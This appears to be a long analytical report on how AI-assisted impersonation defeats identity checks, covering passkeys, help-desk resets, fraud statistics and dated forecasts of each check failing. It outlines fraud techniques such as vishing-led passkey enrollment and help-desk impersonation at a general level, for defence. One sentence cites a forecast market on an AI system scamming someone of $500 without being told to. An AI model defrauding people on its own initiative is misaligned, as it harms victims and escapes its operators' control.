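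Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three countries had delivered a wallet by September. In December a senior Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the Commission was still developing the certification requirements. These reports may be compatible, since a country can launch an app before the rules for certifying it exist. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) gives the new expected date. Banks and very large online platforms should have to accept wallets from late 2027, according to the unofficial tracker *eIDAS 2.0*, though that date depends on further legislation. A European bank therefore probably can't count on most customers having a usable wallet before 2028.

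### Signed media and proof of personhood

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, has a standard for attaching a signed record to a photograph, video or sound file. The record lists the camera or program that produced the file and the edits that followed, and it contains a digital fingerprint of the contents that reveals any later unrecorded change. In *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, Lyu (2025) expects defences to shift towards such signed media as people lose the ability to spot fakes by looking.

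Some cameras and phones, including Google's Pixel 10, now sign pictures as they take them. But many websites strip the signature when someone uploads a file, and most genuine pictures never had one, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of fakery. A signature also doesn't prove that the scene was real, because a camera will sign a photograph of a fake shown on a screen. In 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer found that one of its cameras would sign a picture that another camera had taken. For everyday identity checks, signed media could help show that a company published a video of its chief executive, but it doesn't identify the person on a live call.

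Proof-of-personhood schemes check only whether an account belongs to a human being who doesn't already have one. The best known is World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. It scans people's irises with a purpose-built device, checks that the pattern is new and issues a credential to the person's phone. The company said it had verified more than 12 million people by mid-2025. Such a credential could limit one operator to a few fake accounts on a dating site or marketplace. But its owner can sell or lend it, or let an AI system act under it. It also doesn't show who the owner is, so a parent couldn't use it to tell whether a caller is really their child.

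### Enrolling the wrong person

A key identifies whoever enrolled it. If an impostor opens a bank account with a stolen identity and then creates a passkey, the bank will recognise the impostor as its customer on every later visit. A key issued to the North Korean worker whom KnowBe4 hired would likewise have confirmed him at every login. Strong keys therefore make the first identity check more important, and it may be worth doing that check in person for a wallet or a company treasury.

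Criminals can also attach their own key to someone else's account. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) describes callers who, from April 2026, told employees at several kinds of company that they needed to register a new passkey. The employees went to an imitation of Microsoft's set-up page. The page seems designed to keep them busy while the caller uses the sign-in details they have just given away to register the caller's own passkey in their real account. Microsoft emails the owner whenever a passkey is added, but an owner who believes she has just created one would expect that email. Okta, the identity company where Bordjiba works, had not directly observed anyone taking over a Microsoft account this way.

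The trick works only if the account still accepts a password and a code when someone adds a key. Requiring an existing passkey or an office visit to add a new one would stop it.

### How an impostor got into the Co-op

People lose phones, so every system needs a way to let them back in, often through a conversation with a help desk. On 25 April 2025, criminals got into the network of the Co-op, a British retail and funeral group. Rob Elsey, its chief digital and information officer, described the attack to Parliament in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025).

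Elsey confirmed to an MP that somebody had rung the IT staff under a false name to change a password. The impostor posed as a colleague, answered several security questions correctly and got the account reset. About an hour later the criminals began to misuse it. Security software detected the misuse within minutes and restricted the account, and staff spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking the intruders out of other accounts. By the Sunday they had cut off remote access to the company's systems.

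That was not enough. The following Thursday, software the criminals had left behind tried to contact an outside website, which Elsey said is normally the step before ransomware arrives. The company blocked all outside communication from that part of the network and rebuilt about 40 important machines. It restored service around 14 days later. Shops stayed open, but depots went back to manual processes, and some remote island stores needed priority because their customers had nowhere else to shop. The criminals copied members' names, addresses, contact details and dates of birth. The Co-op says it did not pay a ransom or consider paying one.

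The impostor needed only facts about an employee, which NIST no longer accepts as proof of identity, and did not have to break any encryption or, as far as the evidence shows, clone a voice. Nobody has said whether the employee used a passkey, but one would not have helped if the help desk was willing to replace it based on the same facts.

Marks & Spencer, another British retailer, had suffered a similar intrusion eight days earlier. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the criminals used "sophisticated impersonation", partly involving a third party, and already had the details of the person they were imitating. The company discovered the intrusion two days later. It estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance and other recoveries.

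Norman pointed out that 50,000 people work on the company's systems and an attacker needs to succeed only once. If a help desk turns away 999 of every 1,000 calls from impostors, an impostor has an even chance of getting through after about 700 calls. Automated phone scams cost an estimated 39 cents a call, so 700 calls would cost about $270. A good help desk would notice 700 suspicious calls, but the caller could spread them over many companies.

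The likelihood ratio falls sharply if a help desk gives new keys to impostors. Suppose the genuine employee has her device with her 95% of the time, and one impostor in 10,000 has stolen it and can unlock it. A valid signature then has a ratio of 9,500. If the help desk also gives a new key to one impostor in 100, the ratio for the whole system falls to about 94. If it gives one to an impostor in ten, the ratio is 9.5, about the same as the ratio listeners achieved with human soundalikes.

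Criminals have kept using this route. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned in 2026 of several recent incidents in which support staff reset sign-in protections or enrolled a device that an attacker controlled. Okta describes a group, active since at least June 2026, that calls account owners instead of the help desk. The caller starts a password reset during the call and persuades the owner to approve it. Google Cloud advises companies to add layers of identity checks for resets and new devices.

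Before resetting an employee's access, a company could call them back on the number in the staff directory and have a manager who knows them vouch for them over a separate channel. It can also reduce the number of resets by giving everyone two keys. If each key has a 5% chance of being lost in a year, a company with 50,000 employees would need about 2,500 resets with one key each. With two keys each, lost independently, it would need about 125, few enough to ask those people to come in person. The real number would be higher, because some people will keep both keys in the same bag and lose them together.

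### Stolen devices and deceived owners

A thief who has watched someone type their PIN and then takes the phone may be able to use every key on it. Apple introduced a setting in 2024 that requires a face or fingerprint for sensitive actions away from familiar places, and an hour's delay for some of them. The delay gives the owner time to report the theft.

Malicious software usually can't copy a private key out of the protected chip that holds it, but it can wait until the owner signs in and then use the open session, since most sites don't require a new signature for every click. A bank can limit the damage by asking for a fresh signature for each payment to a new recipient.

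Keys don't protect an owner who chooses to approve a criminal's request. EU rules already tie the approval of an online payment to its amount and recipient, which stops a criminal from changing them afterwards. Fideuram's chairman and head of finance knew the amounts and recipients and believed in the deal, so they would have signed with a key. Someone acting under threat would also sign.

### How long the mathematics will last

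RSA and elliptic-curve signatures rely on mathematical problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve on ordinary computers, though no proof rules one out. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both. Existing quantum computers are far too small, but estimates of the size needed to break a common size of RSA key fell from 20 million quantum bits in 2019 to under a million in 2025.

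In August 2024 NIST published two replacement signature standards designed to resist quantum computers, one based on lattices (grids of points in many dimensions) and one based on hash functions, which wallets also use. Governments have set similar dates for switching to quantum-resistant signatures.

| Official plan | Intermediate date | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| NIST draft, November 2024 | After 2030, discourage 2048-bit RSA and keys of similar strength | After 2035, forbid all RSA and elliptic-curve signatures |
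| UK National Cyber Security Centre, March 2025 | 2031 for the highest-priority systems | 2035 for everything |
| EU member states, June 2025 | End of 2030 for high-risk systems | End of 2035 for medium-risk systems and as many others as feasible |

How urgently a system needs quantum-resistant signatures depends on how long its signatures have to last. A sign-in signature answers one challenge and is useless a minute later, so a quantum computer built in 2040 couldn't misuse a passkey signature from 2026. Websites only need to switch before such a computer exists. A ten-year passport issued in December 2026 will still be valid after NIST's final date for the switch, and its chip can't easily be changed. News photographs may need to stay verifiable for decades. The new signatures are also much larger, which matters on a small chip. The smallest version of NIST's main new standard takes 2,420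 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature.

AI is a less predictable threat, because it can now find new results in cryptography. No known result, from AI or people, makes it possible to forge the full-strength signatures that passkeys, passports and wallets use. Many published attacks apply to weakened versions of a method or to schemes that nobody has deployed. But rapid progress in AI mathematics makes a surprise, such as a fast way to factor large numbers, more likely than it was a few years ago. Systems can hedge by requiring two signatures based on unrelated mathematical problems, so that an impostor has to break both.

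Faulty software and chips are a more immediate danger than faulty mathematics. In 2017 researchers discovered that a widely used chip generated RSA keys with a pattern that made them far easier to break. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards until their holders updated them. AI that is good at finding such mistakes helps both attackers and defenders. Fixes can reach phones within days, but not passports that have already been issued.

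### Privacy, exclusion and dependence

Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups warn the EU wallet could make Europeans easier to track. Even when a customer reveals only that she is over 18, the state's signature on her credential is the same long number every time, so two shops that compare records can tell that she visited both. Wallets can prevent this by carrying a batch of credentials and using each one once, but an issuer that keeps a copy of the signatures and obtains the shops' records could still track her. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the shop that a valid signature exists without showing it, would prevent that too, and the EU would do better to require them than to rely on issuers' promises.

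Biometric data raises a further objection because European law gives it special protection, as data protection advocates point out in Biometric Update's *Germany's EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe's implementation gap*. Passkeys avoid most of this problem because the fingerprint never leaves the device. World has more difficulty because it has to compare each new iris with all the earlier ones, and regulators in Spain and Hong Kong have ordered it to stop scanning. World says it deletes the images and splits the remaining data into fragments that reveal nothing individually.

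Keys also exclude people who lack a suitable phone, share one or can't manage one. The EU regulation makes the wallet voluntary and forbids penalising those who don't use it. That protects people only while the alternatives are good, and a bank that saves money by closing branches has little reason to keep them good. Plug-in security keys and chip cards help people without a phone, though someone has to pay for them. Some blind people may find a key they can unlock by touch easier to use than a check that requires positioning their face in front of a camera.

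Dependence on a few companies is a harder problem. Apple and Google make the software on nearly all smartphones and store many people's passkeys. If Apple locks someone out of their account, they could lose access to a bank, an employer and a government office on the same day. Most people will use whatever their phone offers, even though the standards are open, independent password managers can store passkeys, and Apple has let users move theirs to a rival since 2025. A government wallet that works only on approved phones has the same weakness, so an identity card with its own chip remains a useful backup.

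## What fraud records show

Most frauds get less attention from courts, police and newspapers than the Fideuram and Arup cases did. Official records cover many more cases, but in much less detail. They give a rough idea of how often criminals use AI and a better idea of which identity checks criminals try to beat.

### The FBI's first count

The FBI collects reports of online crime from the public, and 2025 was the first year for which it published a separate count of those involving AI. Of that year's 1,008,597 complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI. Those complaints reported losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion the FBI recorded for all online crime.

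| Type of crime | AI-linked complaints | AI-linked losses | Share of all losses to that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier to divert a company's money) | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support fraud | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
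| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| All AI-linked complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Confidence fraud includes distress calls, in which the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to AI-linked distress calls.

The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it contains any reference to AI, without requiring anyone to confirm that AI was used. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* nevertheless describes the $632 million as confirmed AI-assisted fraud. The label would apply to someone who lost money to a fake fund that promised profits from an AI trading program, even if a person following a script did all the talking. It would leave out anyone who exchanged messages with a chatbot for months without suspecting it.

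The breakdown is also incomplete. The FBI assigns each complaint a single type of crime, but the types in its AI tables add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million. The FBI doesn't explain why about 8,900 complaints and $95 million are missing.

### Strangers and celebrities

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-linked losses. According to the FBI, criminals use AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations at once and make videos in which celebrities or chief executives appear to recommend an investment. Victims don't personally know the people they talk to or see in the videos.

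Frauds that imitate somebody the victim knows fall mainly under business email compromise and distress calls, which together account for about $35 million, or 4% of AI-linked losses. This estimate is generous, because the AI in a business fraud may only have written an email. Even if all the confidence and romance losses and all the unexplained $95 million were included, the share would be only about 16%.

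The AI-linked business email losses reported to the FBI in 2025 come from 135 complaints averaging $224,000 each, so the total could change greatly from one year to the next. The fraud at Fideuram alone took more than three times that total.

### Rare, or just unrecognised?

Criminals may seldom imitate people their victims know, or they may do it often without victims noticing or reporting the AI. The FBI favours the second explanation for investment fraud. It argues that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, because only $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses was linked to AI. But the difference could also exist because most investment fraudsters don't use AI.

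Victims probably miss a lot of AI. INTERPOL (2026) said in October, when launching an awareness campaign, that public understanding of how criminals use deepfakes remains low. A clerk who pays a false invoice after reading a fluent email cannot know whether a person or a model wrote it. The 1% figure for business email compromise is therefore nearly useless as a measure of AI-written text.

Victims probably overlook AI less often in fake distress calls than in emails, and sometimes report it when there was none. A mother who sends money to her "son" will sooner or later speak to her real son and learn that someone imitated him. She may well blame AI even if the caller was only a stranger sobbing on a bad line, a trick older than voice cloning. Embarrassment may keep many of these victims from reporting at all, as it may in romance and investment fraud.

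Another way to test the two explanations is to look at losses to crimes that depend on impersonation, whether or not they are labelled as AI. If cloning had made it much easier to pass for a boss, a bank or a relative, these losses should have risen even if nobody noticed the AI. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which compiles the records of British banks, has no AI category but does record losses to impersonation. Losses to fraud in which criminals pose as a chief executive fell to £5.6 million in 2025, the lowest since 2021. Losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police (£55.5 million) and losses to other kinds of impersonation were both the lowest since 2020.

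British banks have to refund many victims of such frauds, so they have good reason to prevent them, and they try to do so by checking payees' names and warning customers during payments. Losses may therefore have fallen more because controls improved than because impostors became less convincing. The records also include only cases in which someone lost money, so they would leave out even a large number of failed calls. Frauds starting by phone or text fell from 45% of losses in 2022 to 28% in 2025, but the share of losses whose origin the banks couldn't establish rose from 4% to 24%.

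American figures suggest the opposite. Among people aged 60 and over, reported losses to business email compromise rose 48% between 2024 and 2025, and losses to confidence and romance fraud rose 50%. That age group's losses to all online crime rose 59%, so impersonation of bosses and relatives did not drive the increase. Losses to government impersonation roughly doubled, but impostors don't need a clone to pose as officials the victim has never met.

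The two explanations probably apply to different crimes. Victims miss most of the AI in emails and text chats, while cloned voices of relatives and colleagues were still fairly uncommon in 2025. The evidence that they were uncommon is weaker than the FBI's $5 million figure alone suggests, because nobody has checked a sample of ordinary distress calls to see how many used a clone.

### Counting AI outside the United States

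In Britain, the City of London Police count fraud reports in which the victim names AI as a factor. They recorded 193 in the year to March 2025 and 956 the following year, and losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, according to Report Fraud's *City of London Police intelligence assessment highlights emerging fraud trends*. As in the United States, investment fraud was the largest group, and victims often described AI-generated videos of trusted public figures.

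The British figures are far too low to measure how much criminals use AI. Report Fraud (2026) estimates that there were 4.1 million fraud incidents in the year to December 2024, so 193 reports would mean that AI played a part in about one in 21,000. It also puts reported fraud losses for 2024/25 at £2.6 billion, of which £1.2 million is 0.05%. Even the later £9.6 million would be only about 0.4% of that total, roughly a tenth of the American share. Since 70% of fraud in Britain has an international element, some of the same gangs probably work in both countries, and most of the difference is likely to come from how people report AI and how the authorities label it.

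Investment Week's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's financial regulator, which appears to use the police figures. If so, the 395% rise covers all AI-linked reports, not just investment scams. The rise also starts from a very small base, and some of it may come from a change in reporting. Report Fraud's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* says a new national reporting service replaced the old one in December 2025, partway through the second year.

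The three cases that Hong Kong's police had recorded by June 2024 fall into a narrower category, fraud involving deepfakes. The Arup case alone made losses in that category very large. The American, British and Hong Kong counts can't sensibly be ranked against one another, because mentions of AI, victims' beliefs that AI was involved and deepfake cases on police files are different things.

Some official judgments don't rest on counts. The National Assessment Centre (2026), which assesses serious crime for the British government, considers it likely that the fraud threat grew between 2023 and 2025 and says that criminals are using generative AI more. Its view is useful because its staff have access to intelligence, but it doesn't estimate how fast the threat or the use of AI is growing.

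### Numbers that travel well

CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software, published *Deepfake voice scam news today* (2026) in October with a headline that 77% lost money to voice scams. The figure comes from a 2023 survey of about 7,000 adults in seven countries by McAfee, which sells security software. Roughly one in ten said they had received a message in a cloned voice, and 77% of those said they had lost money.

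The 77% therefore represents about 540 people who believed that a cloned voice had contacted them. People who lost money had a strong reason to find out what had happened and remember it. People who hung up, or never learned that the voice was a clone, were much less likely to say yes to the first question, so the figure can't be the chance that a cloned voice succeeds.

The survey's answers also can't be right for the whole population. If one American adult in ten had received such a message by spring 2023 and 77% of them had lost money, more than 19 million people would have been victims. The FBI received about one million complaints about online crime of every kind in all of 2025.

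Percentage increases from security companies need a similar check. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, says in UK Finance's report that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62% in 2025. In the same report, the banks' count of cases in which a customer was tricked into sending money rose by 7%. Both figures can be right because BioCatch's includes failed attempts. If they covered the same customers, the share of attempts that succeeded would have fallen by about a third (1.07 ÷ 1.62 = 0.66).

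A company's count can also rise when fraud hasn't become more common. Suppose its software examines 10 million video checks and flags 1,000 fakes. The next year the company wins new clients, and its software examines 20 million checks and catches twice the share of fakes. It now flags 4,000, so the company can truthfully announce a 300% rise, although the share of checks that are fake hasn't changed.

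Newspapers sometimes attribute losses to AI that the records don't link to it. *FBI Cyber Crime Center Reports AI Deepfakes And Bots Stole $21 Billion* (Chaiyaporn, 2026) attributed the FBI's entire total to AI, though that total is about 23 times the losses linked to AI. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* treats the two-thirds of British payment scams that began online as a sign that scammers are using AI. But the online share has fallen every year since 2022, when it was 78%, though banks have also become less sure where many cases began.

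beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's $893 million. The federation's estimates for cryptocurrency losses and for all online crime are also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have multiplied every line by the same allowance for unreported crime. The $6.3 billion therefore relies on the FBI's loose definition and adds no evidence about AI.

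Tallies of press reports miss nearly all small frauds, which is the opposite fault from police records. Suppose criminals commit 1,000 frauds of $5,000 each and one of $25 million, and newspapers cover the big one and five of the others. The average loss in the press tally is about $4.2 million, while the true average is about $30,000. Press tallies also date frauds by when they became news, so the Fideuram transfers, which took place in February, would appear in autumn.

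### What the records can tell a forecaster

Fraud records lag years behind what the technology can do. A journalist got past his bank's voice check with a cloned voice in February 2023, but the FBI had no AI label in its 2023 or 2024 data, and its 2025 figures came out in 2026. Some of the delay arises because people can take years to realise that an investment or a romance was false. UK Finance logs a loss when the bank confirms the fraud, so many cases in its 2025 figures began earlier. The annual totals available in December 2026 mostly reflect fraud committed with tools from 2025 or earlier.

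High fraud numbers are better evidence than low ones. If thousands of people report losing money through a particular check, it became easy to beat some time ago. If hardly anyone does, the check may still work, criminals may not have tried to beat it yet, or the frauds may be going unrecognised. For example, British losses from criminals getting into telephone banking accounts fell by 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record, and UK Finance partly credits voice biometrics. Yet the City of London Police have reports from victims who believe that criminals used cloned voices to get past telephone banking security. Fewer customers now bank by phone, so criminals may have moved on before seriously testing the voice check.

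The records are more informative about which checks criminals need to beat. UK Finance distinguishes between payments that a criminal diverts from a genuine recipient and payments that reach the intended recipient, who turns out to be a fraudster. To divert a payment, the criminal has to impersonate someone real, such as a solicitor, a boss or the bank. A fake shop, investment or romance needs only an invented person, and a victim who calls the number on the website to check will reach the criminals.

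| British payment fraud | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted from a genuine recipient | About £160 million | About £139 million |
| Sent to a fraudulent seller, investment, lover or the like | About £324 million | About £437 million |

Diverted payments fell from more than half of the losses in 2020 to less than a quarter now. UK Finance says that payee checks and warnings work better against diverted payments. Criminals seem to be moving towards frauds in which the victim has no real person to check. This shift should slow the spread of scams that clone relatives and colleagues, even as cloning gets easier.

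Callbacks also look reliable in these figures. The FBI received 971 complaints of SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17 million, compared with 24,768 complaints and $3.05 billion for business email compromise. Each complaint gets only one heading, so some SIM swaps will be counted under others. Even so, most criminals who take a company's money clearly don't do it by taking over a phone number.

One-time codes look much weaker, because criminals can ask victims for them. The FBI counted about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses from account takeovers, and its warning describes criminals posing as bank support staff. British banks report the same trick with codes for card payments.

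Some failures are almost completely missing from loss figures. The FBI notes that impostors in online job interviews usually want access to a company's network, so the $13 million recorded for AI-linked employment fraud understates the problem with video interviews. The FBI's figure for ransomware losses, $32 million in 2025, excludes lost business, wages and repair costs. Marks & Spencer expected to lose £300 million in profit after criminals used impersonation to get into its systems. An American retailer in the same position could report a loss close to zero under the FBI's rules for ransomware.

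Britain's National Fraud Database received more than 220,000 cases between January and June 2026, a record for the first half of a year. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the surge to account takeover and identity fraud, which both depend on fooling an institution about who a customer is. Identity checks at help desks and in remote account opening may therefore be failing faster than the fraud totals suggest.

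## When each check is likely to fail

Annual fraud totals trail the technology by a year or more, so they aren't enough to establish when a check fails. The history of voice cloning is a better guide, because criminals have had longer to use it than any other AI imitation. Earlier forecasts help too, now that some of their deadlines have passed or are close.

### How earlier predictions turned out

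In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. Its analysts scored each of the 26 kinds of fraud that the FBI tracks for its exposure to AI, then assumed a growth rate for each under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. The starting figure is close to the total Americans reported losing to online crime of any kind in 2023, so the $40 billion probably includes fraud that doesn't involve AI, though people often quote it as the cost of AI-enabled fraud. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) puts the 2024 total 33% above 2023's, which implies about $12.5 billion for 2023.

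Deloitte's forecast has been close so far if it is read as a forecast of losses from all online crime. Its growth rate of 32% a year leads to $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. That is already close to the $22 billion that Deloitte's conservative scenario gave for 2027, according to Biometric Update. The main forecast of $40 billion for 2027 will probably still prove too high, because losses would have to grow by 38% a year to reach it, and PPC Land, a trade publication, puts growth in 2025 at 26%.

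The forecast is far too high as an estimate of fraud that used AI. The FBI linked $893 million in losses to AI in 2025, about 4% of the $21.4 billion forecast. iTnews reports that the bureau thinks its figure may be too low, but the true figure would have to be 24 times as high to match the forecast. Deloitte's aggressive scenario for email fraud, $11.5 billion by 2027, also looks too high. The FBI put losses from business email compromise at $2.7 billion in 2022 and $3 billion in 2025.

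The research and advisory company Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2026 deepfake attacks would lead 30% of enterprises to stop treating face biometrics as reliable in isolation. Its headline didn't say that the prediction was only about faces, so many people quote the figure as if it covered identity checks in general. Nobody seems to have published a survey asking companies about this, so we can't tell whether the prediction came true. *Deepfake Statistics 2026* (Ucar) reports that Gartner now assumes 40% by 2027. This suggests that Gartner's analysts still believe in the trend, but it isn't evidence that their earlier prediction was right.

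In December 2025 the computer scientist Siwei Lyu expected that in 2026 software would synthesise entire video-call participants live, and that scammers would use responsive avatars instead of fixed videos. Companies now sell conversational avatars for customer service, but the known frauds haven't used them. The fake Singaporean prime minister of 2026 was a recording with one line prepared for the victim, and the live fakes in the Hong Kong romance scams put a new face on a human operator. With under four weeks of the year left, Lyu seems to have been right about the software but too early in expecting scammers to use it, though a case from 2026 could still come to light.

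Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a more accurate prediction about text. Its January 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, forecast that by 2025 everyone, however well trained, would find it hard to tell whether an email or password-reset request was genuine. That was right about the wording of a message, but a recipient can still tell by checking the sending account or calling the supposed sender.

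Other forecasts have missed in both directions. In July 2020 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, judged the financial threat from synthetic media to be low and found experts deeply divided on how fast it would grow. Pindrop, which sells voice security to call centres, expected fraud attempts to rise by 4% in 2024 but measured a 26% rise, according to Ucar. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 211 people gave a 75% chance that a damaging deepfake would make front-page news in 2023. Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022) records that one did, though a single correct forecast is weak evidence of good judgment.

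In this small record, forecasters predicted what the software could do more accurately than how criminals would use it. Imitations arrived on time or early, but the frauds that depended on them came later and in smaller numbers than predicted.

Newer forecasts mostly concern budgets and general threat levels. Datos Insights' *Five Forces Reshaping Fraud Prevention by 2030* reports that 96% of 114 fraud executives expect AI-powered threats to grow over five years. The fraud-detection company BioCatch paid for the research. A more recent Deloitte forecast is that American losses from payments that customers are tricked into making will rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028. That is about 16% a year, half the growth rate in Deloitte's 2024 forecast.

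NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, which means a 25–35% chance on the British government's scale. That gives little reassurance about identity checks, because the forecast concerns breaking into computers, which takes more skill than a phone scam, and AI agents have improved a great deal since. In July 2025, Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, a thinly traded market, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would scam somebody out of at least $500 before 2030 without instructions to do so. None of these forecasts gives a date when a particular check will fail.

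### Dates from the voice record

Google's WaveNet showed in 2016 that a neural network could generate lifelike speech. Sun and colleagues report that in 2019 fraudsters took $243,000 from a British energy company by imitating the chief executive of its parent company. In a larger case that became public in October 2021, a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates approved a $35 million transfer after hearing the synthetic voice of an executive the manager had spoken to before, according to Jagtiani and colleagues. By 2023, a research system could copy a voice from a few seconds of audio, and commercial cloning services soon cost a few dollars a month.

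The table sets these dates beside those for other imitations. The dates for common use are the least certain.

| Imitation | First known success | Cheap for ordinary criminals | Common in fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 2019 | 2023 | About 2025 for strangers; not yet for people the victim knows |
| Live video of a stranger | 2022 | 2024 | About 2025 |
| Live video of someone the victim knows | 2024 | Not yet | Not yet |
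| Writing style, by a model trained on the person's messages | 2025 | 2025 | Unknown |
| Answers to questions about facts on record | 2008 or earlier | 2026, by automated research | Before AI |

Voice cloning became cheap enough for ordinary criminals about four years after its first fraud, and common among strangers about two years after that. Faked video of strangers took about two years to become cheap. Writing-style imitation had no such gap, because the first system that fooled a large share of a person's friends cost less than $5 to train. The gap between a first success and a cheap tool is therefore shrinking, probably because each new imitation can reuse the models, computers and criminal markets that the last one created.

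The time between a tool becoming cheap and its use in fraud becoming common hasn't shrunk in the same way. Criminals have been able to clone relatives' voices cheaply for three years but still seem to do it rarely.

The forecast for each check starts from these gaps, then adjusts for countermeasures and for how badly impostors need to beat that check. For live video of somebody the victim knows, the first known success was the fake Ukrainian diplomat of 2024. A cheap version would follow in 2028 if it takes four years, as it did for voice, or in 2026 if it takes two, as it did for strangers' faces. Criminals have less need to hurry because recordings have worked well enough, so 2028 is the better central guess, with a fair chance of 2027.

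### The forecast

The probabilities below are the author's judgments of how likely each check is to have reached its next stage by the date shown. The author used no formula, and readers who weigh the evidence differently can adjust the numbers.

"Holding" means that no impostor is known to have passed the check with the help of AI. "Uninformative" means that the check has a likelihood ratio below 1.5 against the impostors who actually try, including those who make little effort. A check can therefore be worthless against a well-prepared impostor and still have some value overall.

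| Check | Stage in December 2026 | Next stage | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice of a stranger | Uninformative | None | – | – | The listener has nothing to compare it with |
| Voice of someone you know | Cheaply beatable | Uninformative | 20% | 60% | Fear or hurry stops people comparing |
| Live video of a stranger | Cheaply beatable | Uninformative | 50% | 85% | The impostor also supplies the photographs |
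| Live video of someone you know | Beatable | Cheaply beatable | 45% | 85% | Viewers who listen without asking anything |
| Video with challenges, at an institution | Beatable | Cheaply beatable | 45% | 80% | Developers can train software on known challenges |
| Writing style | Cheaply beatable | Uninformative | 45% | 85% | Short messages and stolen mailboxes |
| Facts on record | Cheaply beatable | Uninformative | 70% | 95% | Breached and public records |
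| Shared memories | Beatable | Cheaply beatable | 15% | 50% | Written traces, and excuses for forgetting |
| Code words | Beatable | Cheaply beatable | 3% | 10% | Reuse, and people who say the word when asked |
| Callback to a known number | Beatable | Cheaply beatable | 3% | 10% | Nobody makes the call |
| Meeting someone you know | Holding | Beatable | Under 1% | 2% | Acquaintances you have met only once or twice |
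| In-person document check | Beatable | Cheaply beatable | 2% | 7% | Matching a stranger's face to a photograph |
| Cryptographic keys, including recovery | Beatable | Cheaply beatable | 25% | 45% | Help desks that hand out new keys |

**Voice.** In the listening tests, a stranger's voice was already close to useless as evidence. A familiar voice is still some evidence, mainly because many impostors don't bother to clone one, but that will change as cloning becomes an ordinary feature of scam software. The 60% figure allows for the possibility that criminals will keep preferring scams that don't need a clone.

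**Live video.** Asking a stranger for a video call still stops impostors who avoid video, but they will have less reason to avoid it as face swaps get cheaper. Impersonating a particular manager live is harder, but most of the remaining obstacles are technical, and developers have been overcoming those as fast as expected.

**Video with challenges.** In tests, asking people on camera to turn their heads still exposes most face swaps, but criminals have a strong motive to beat this check because one success opens a bank account. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a March 2026 report that AI kits for getting past bank security were selling for $300 each. Since 2025, a European specification, CEN/TS 18099, has set out tests of whether products can detect video inserted in place of the camera feed, but *Deepfake Identity Threats*, by the identity company Daon, reports that few suppliers have completed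 the testing. Ucar cites figures from Sumsub, another identity company, in which the share of checks that were fraudulent fell from 2.6% to 2.2% in 2025, while the share of those frauds that Sumsub calls sophisticated rose from 10% to 28%.

**Writing style.** Training a model on someone's messages is already cheap, so when this check fails depends on how many impostors do it. The check will keep working longest where an impostor has no samples to copy, or where two people write to each other at length every day.

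**Questions about facts on record** now catch only impostors who haven't researched their target, and there will be few of those once software compiles profiles automatically. Institutions that ask about last month's purchases may be protected a little longer.

**Shared memories.** Software can already search a victim's messages for the answers, so how soon this check fails depends on how many accounts are broken into. The 50% figure for 2030 also reflects the growing amount of private information that AI assistants store.

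**Code words.** Criminals already trick people out of bank passwords and one-time codes, and they can get a family's code word the same way, so "beatable" is a fair description even without a famous case. The chance of failure stays low because a gang would have to con each family separately, and most families don't have a code word.

**Callbacks.** Carriers could make phone numbers easier to steal by replacing shop staff with chatbots that a persuasive caller can fool. That possibility accounts for much of the 10%. The figures don't count frauds in which nobody calls back.

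**Meeting in person.** To impersonate someone you know, an attacker would need a robot or mask that could pass close inspection, and neither is close to that good. At a counter, better image software helps impostors make passport photos that blend two people's faces, but someone still has to show up and risk arrest each time.

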